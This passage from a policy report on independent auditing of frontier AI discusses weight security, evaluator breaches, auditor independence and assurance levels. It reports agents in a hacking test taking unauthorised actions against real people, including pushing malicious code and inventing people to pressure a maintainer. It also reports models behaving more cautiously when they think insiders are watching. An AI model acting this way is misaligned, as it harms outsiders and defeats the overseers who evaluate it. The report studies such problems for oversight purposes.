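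Proofs of this kind are useful because a service may not be running the model it claims to run. In mid-2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's open Llama models, and 11 gave answers whose statistical pattern differed from that of Meta's published weights. A check that needs less computing has the company record a fingerprint of the model's activations, which someone else with the weights can recompute. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could defeat this check by writing any answer it liked, running the model on that text and recording a matching fingerprint. Proofs and fingerprints can help establish which model an auditor tested, but they do not show why the model behaves as it does.

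### RAND's security levels

How well an investigator must protect a model depends on who might try to steal it. In 2024 a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for model weights. In its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the evaluator Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights.

| Level | What a system at this level can probably stop |
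|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers |
| 5 | Most of those attackers' top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, but they do not publish enough for outsiders to confirm this. Level 5 is still mostly an aspiration, and RAND says only that a system at that level could "plausibly" stop such attacks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

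If a company with level 3 security gave its weights to a regulator with level 2 security, thieves would target the regulator. A body that wants its own copy therefore needs security at least as good as the company's for as long as it keeps the copy. An auditor who only receives scores from the company's machines needs much less security.

### Two attacks on METR

In March 2026, attackers obtained one of METR's keys, even though METR already had strict rules for sensitive data and a security certification. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. The app was meant to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled that requirement. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key, which the agent provided.

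Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the spending and had no way to set a spending limit on the key. METR's normal work also produces heavy usage and strange error messages, so its staff were used to both.

The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential information, so the attacker gained only what they could have bought. METR had limited the damage by separating sensitive work from ordinary work. The theft could have been much worse if the researcher had held a key to an unreleased model or to one without safeguards.

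In May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public website for viewing transcripts made an internal database reachable. Someone had included some sensitive model data in that database by mistake.

An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate systems and added spending alerts where it can. To its credit, it explained both incidents in detail. It called them near misses, which seems right. They show that a specialist evaluator with confidential data can make ordinary mistakes.

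### A test that reached real people

An evaluator that leaks nothing can still cause harm if the model it is testing acts on the outside world. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so it could measure the models' full abilities.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

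The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July before AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Some agents had received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the permitted limits, but others misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI concluded that it needed to monitor tests as they run, control internet access more tightly, and check that each task can be solved as intended.

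Anthropic found a related problem in tests built by one of its outside evaluation partners. In four incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anyone who receives access without filters therefore needs to be able to contain the model as well as protect it.

### Whether small regulators can hold access safely

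Few equality bodies or ombudsmen could match METR's security, let alone that of a government institute with its own security team. A body the size of the European Ombudsman's office should not keep a frontier model's weights on its premises. Even where the law binds a regulator's staff to secrecy, hackers could still steal the weights.

A key for black-box access that expires after a month and allows 10,000 questions would be enough to run the 3,140-decision test three times. If someone stole it, the company could cancel it, and the loss would be much smaller than METR's. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry dates and a check of the evaluator's security before access begins. A small body could meet both requirements, especially if it kept its test questions and results off its public website.

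The body could ask for scores calculated from activations on the company's machines or in an enclave. It would need an expert to design the analysis but would not have to store anything a thief could use to rebuild the model.

Rights bodies most often need documents, which are harder to protect because a regulator cannot reduce an internal report on bias to a 2-byte score. The regulator could read sensitive files on a secure server run by the company or another authority, and copy only the passages it needs as evidence. Many of these bodies already handle medical records and complaints about named people, so they know how to keep files confidential, though they may never have had to protect them from a foreign intelligence service.

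They can more easily avoid an accident like the one at the British institute. Testing whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, for example, requires no internet access or agents, and the filters against cyberattacks can stay on.

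## Who chooses, pays and vets the auditors

A company that can choose its auditor can also turn one away. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had investigated OpenAI's incidents. Either institute might have done the job well, but Anthropic chose between them even though it was the company under examination.

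Nine days later Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out an evaluator with other significant business of this kind.

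### How choice and payment affect a verdict

Auditors have to make many judgements, such as how large a gap in interview rates between groups to tolerate. Suppose five honest auditors would pass a hiring tool with a gap of up to 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 percentage points. A company whose tool has a 7-point gap can pass by hiring the most lenient auditor, who may never learn why it was chosen. An auditor that hopes for another contract also has a reason to decide doubtful cases in the company's favour.

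The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. The best-known warning from accounting is the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid the company's debts.

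The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists found that these firms systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. In their 2013 paper, they reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and that the plants then polluted less.

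The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Measurements are also easier to repeat on a chimney than on an AI model. For example, no second team could have rerun the encrypted model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Ways to loosen the tie

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who refuse payment | The company, with the evaluator's agreement | Donors | The company can withdraw access |
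| A pooled or public fund | The fund's managers | Companies jointly, or taxpayers | Money does not open the company's doors |
| An expert approved by a regulator | The company nominates and the regulator decides | The company | It needs a law and a competent regulator |
| A licensed private verifier | Usually the company, from a list | Usually the company | The company can pick the most lenient |
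| State inspectors | The government | Taxpayers | Few specialists, and political pressure |

METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies, a spokesperson told Axios (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It does use free credits for their models, which are worth a lot of money to a nonprofit. Refusing fees limits how fast an evaluator can grow. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and at risk of depending directly on money from the companies whose products they test.

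Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be roughly 0.3% of the firm's revenue each year, so losing the contract would hurt it much less than losing a main client would hurt a small evaluator. The business the two companies do together is probably a bigger temptation than the fee.

A pooled fund would deal with both problems if its managers were independent of the companies that paid into it. If the companies appointed the managers, the companies would still be choosing their auditors, but jointly instead of separately. Insurers might be better funders, since an insurer that relies on a lenient audit has to pay for the resulting accidents. But a discrimination claim may cost too little to interest an insurer, and a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay.

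Britain's data protection regulator already has a version of the third arrangement, the report by an "approved person". It covers only data protection, but the procedure would suit other subjects. The company can propose someone who understands its technology, but it doesn't make the final choice.

Licensing works only if someone can revoke the licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. They also propose disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. Several of the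 co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain business from wider auditing but would also have to meet these rules.

Unlike private evaluators, state inspectors have no client to please, and those at the European Commission can use legal force. But a government can pressure its own staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. Curi reports that the White House favours having the industry find ways to police itself.

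### Four levels of assurance

A reader who learns that a company "passed an audit" needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident one can be in an audit's conclusions. These levels differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what a developer hands over.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Reliance on the company | Position in January 2026 |
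|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy reliance on information the company provides | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as a whole | Less reliance on its statements, and more non-public information | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
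| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | None that would let such deception succeed | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access should grow with the assurance level. In the paper, this access includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, meaning models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

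Most evaluations in 2026 were modest by this scale. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from records that OpenAI selected, although they also checked a random sample of messages, a kind of check that higher levels would require. METR's team at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, since it can examine much of the company from the inside. Neither arrangement could rule out deception by a determined company.

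Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a certificate for a hiring tool could expire when the supplier replaces the underlying language model. This would partly address the model swaps that Verma and colleagues describe, if someone monitors for them.

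### The EU's scoring system

The EU's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators but leaves open who counts as one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026 at which the AI Office presented a proposal to 19 organisations. The office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the field in which they assess a risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

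The participants were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its replies in October. These replies reflect its current views, which it may revise.

A score can capture degrees of independence that a yes-or-no test would miss. But if the office adds the marks together, a very skilled evaluator with close ties to a company could outrank a more independent one. A minimum mark for independence would prevent that. Operational influence may be the hardest to judge, since embedded evaluators work on a company's premises and often on its equipment. Anthropic uses a similar criterion when it chooses evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

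The office chose the workshop's participants partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, so some of them will presumably receive scores under the system they helped to shape. The office could hardly have found that expertise elsewhere, but the overlap is a good reason to consult others before it settles the criteria.

### Who may audit under American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would have outside experts evaluate whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomes the bill because it would create a market in independent verification, which would attract engineers, cybersecurity researchers, auditors and eventually insurers. A market would help with the shortage of evaluators, but if companies could freely choose among them, it would also reproduce the conflict of interest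 that Enron's auditor had.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a licensing requirement, new evaluators could start work quickly, but none would face the threat of losing a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

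Such a clause might affect two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creates a registry of evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require companies to embed evaluators and whether it should define an adequate audit. A definition matters because a registry lists the evaluators a company can hire but doesn't specify how much the company should show them.

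The federal government has meanwhile settled for voluntary pledges. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review their compliance. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

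The companies' preferred approach leaves most of these decisions to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results. One role it gives assessors is to confirm that a developer did its own assessment properly. This can catch careless work, but an assessor who only checks the developer's tests will not find a risk the developer never tested for.

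### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors.

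On 5 October both labs still wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, which gives Anthropic no veto.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. New firms make more mistakes, but they also have the least power to resist pressure, and readers have no earlier reports to judge them by. A right to correct factual errors would let the company fix these mistakes without letting it hold a report back. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve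 whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can mention large cuts.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Having an employee sit in on interviews would end candid conversation. The ban would protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and prevent comparisons like METR's report on four companies.

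### Evaluators' ties to the companies and to one another

Some of the sharpest criticism concerns evaluators' personal connections. Critics have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members regard AI as a threat to human survival. Curi also reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

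METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and AI safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Both replies are reasonable, but they still leave readers relying on the integrity of the people involved, and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to reduce that reliance.

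In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. It also requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it but does not expressly forbid the competitor to control it. He also objects that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, so an evaluator could refuse a company's money and still depend on donations from its shareholders. Adding a few questions to a disclosure form would easily close most of these gaps, but no form would remove evaluators' hope of being invited back, which he also raises.

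It is hard to tell whether shared beliefs lead evaluators to overstate or understate AI's dangers. An evaluator who thinks AI may kill everyone has a motive to exaggerate them, while one with friends at the company has a motive to play them down. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report partly agreed with the company and partly contradicted it, so it doesn't clearly show either bias. Shared beliefs probably affect which questions evaluators ask more than how they answer them.

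In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI denies that the evaluators are independent. His more basic objection is that evaluations move the burden of proof away from the companies. If outsiders have to find a danger before anyone acts, a company benefits whenever they run out of time. EU discrimination law can instead make the company disprove a well-supported suspicion. Audits need not shift the burden away from companies if, as Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor checks claims that the company has to make and support.

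### What an audit can miss

Evaluators also have to turn access into findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* raises the question of how to ensure that their results are useful. The auditing games support the title's claim, because investigators who could see a model's internals often did no better than those who couldn't. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor given a million documents achieves as little as one given nothing. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that their team needs a counterpart for every role among the developers.

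Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk at the company, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it difficult to criticise staff who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, grades independence from low to high (CDT, 2025).

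The model may also respond differently to an insider. According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August that frontier models gave slightly more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. An evaluator who tests a model through a company account might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed audits could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It requires employers to publish results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. It applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for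 themselves whether their tools do. In a study published in 2024, researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18.

New York at least asked about discrimination, whereas the White House accord concerns model safety and the FRONTIER Act's outside experts would look at catastrophic risks. Equality bodies and ombudsmen rarely take part in deciding what to examine. The AI Office selected its workshop participants for their evaluations of general-purpose models and their leading thinking on AI governance, especially systemic risk. Few equality bodies could compete on either criterion.

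An equality body could contribute without running an audit. It knows which complaints recur, and could ask an auditor to test whether a model marks down job applicants for a career break. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give their unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. An equality body that received the relevant chapter under a duty of secrecy could use it to decide which employer to investigate next.
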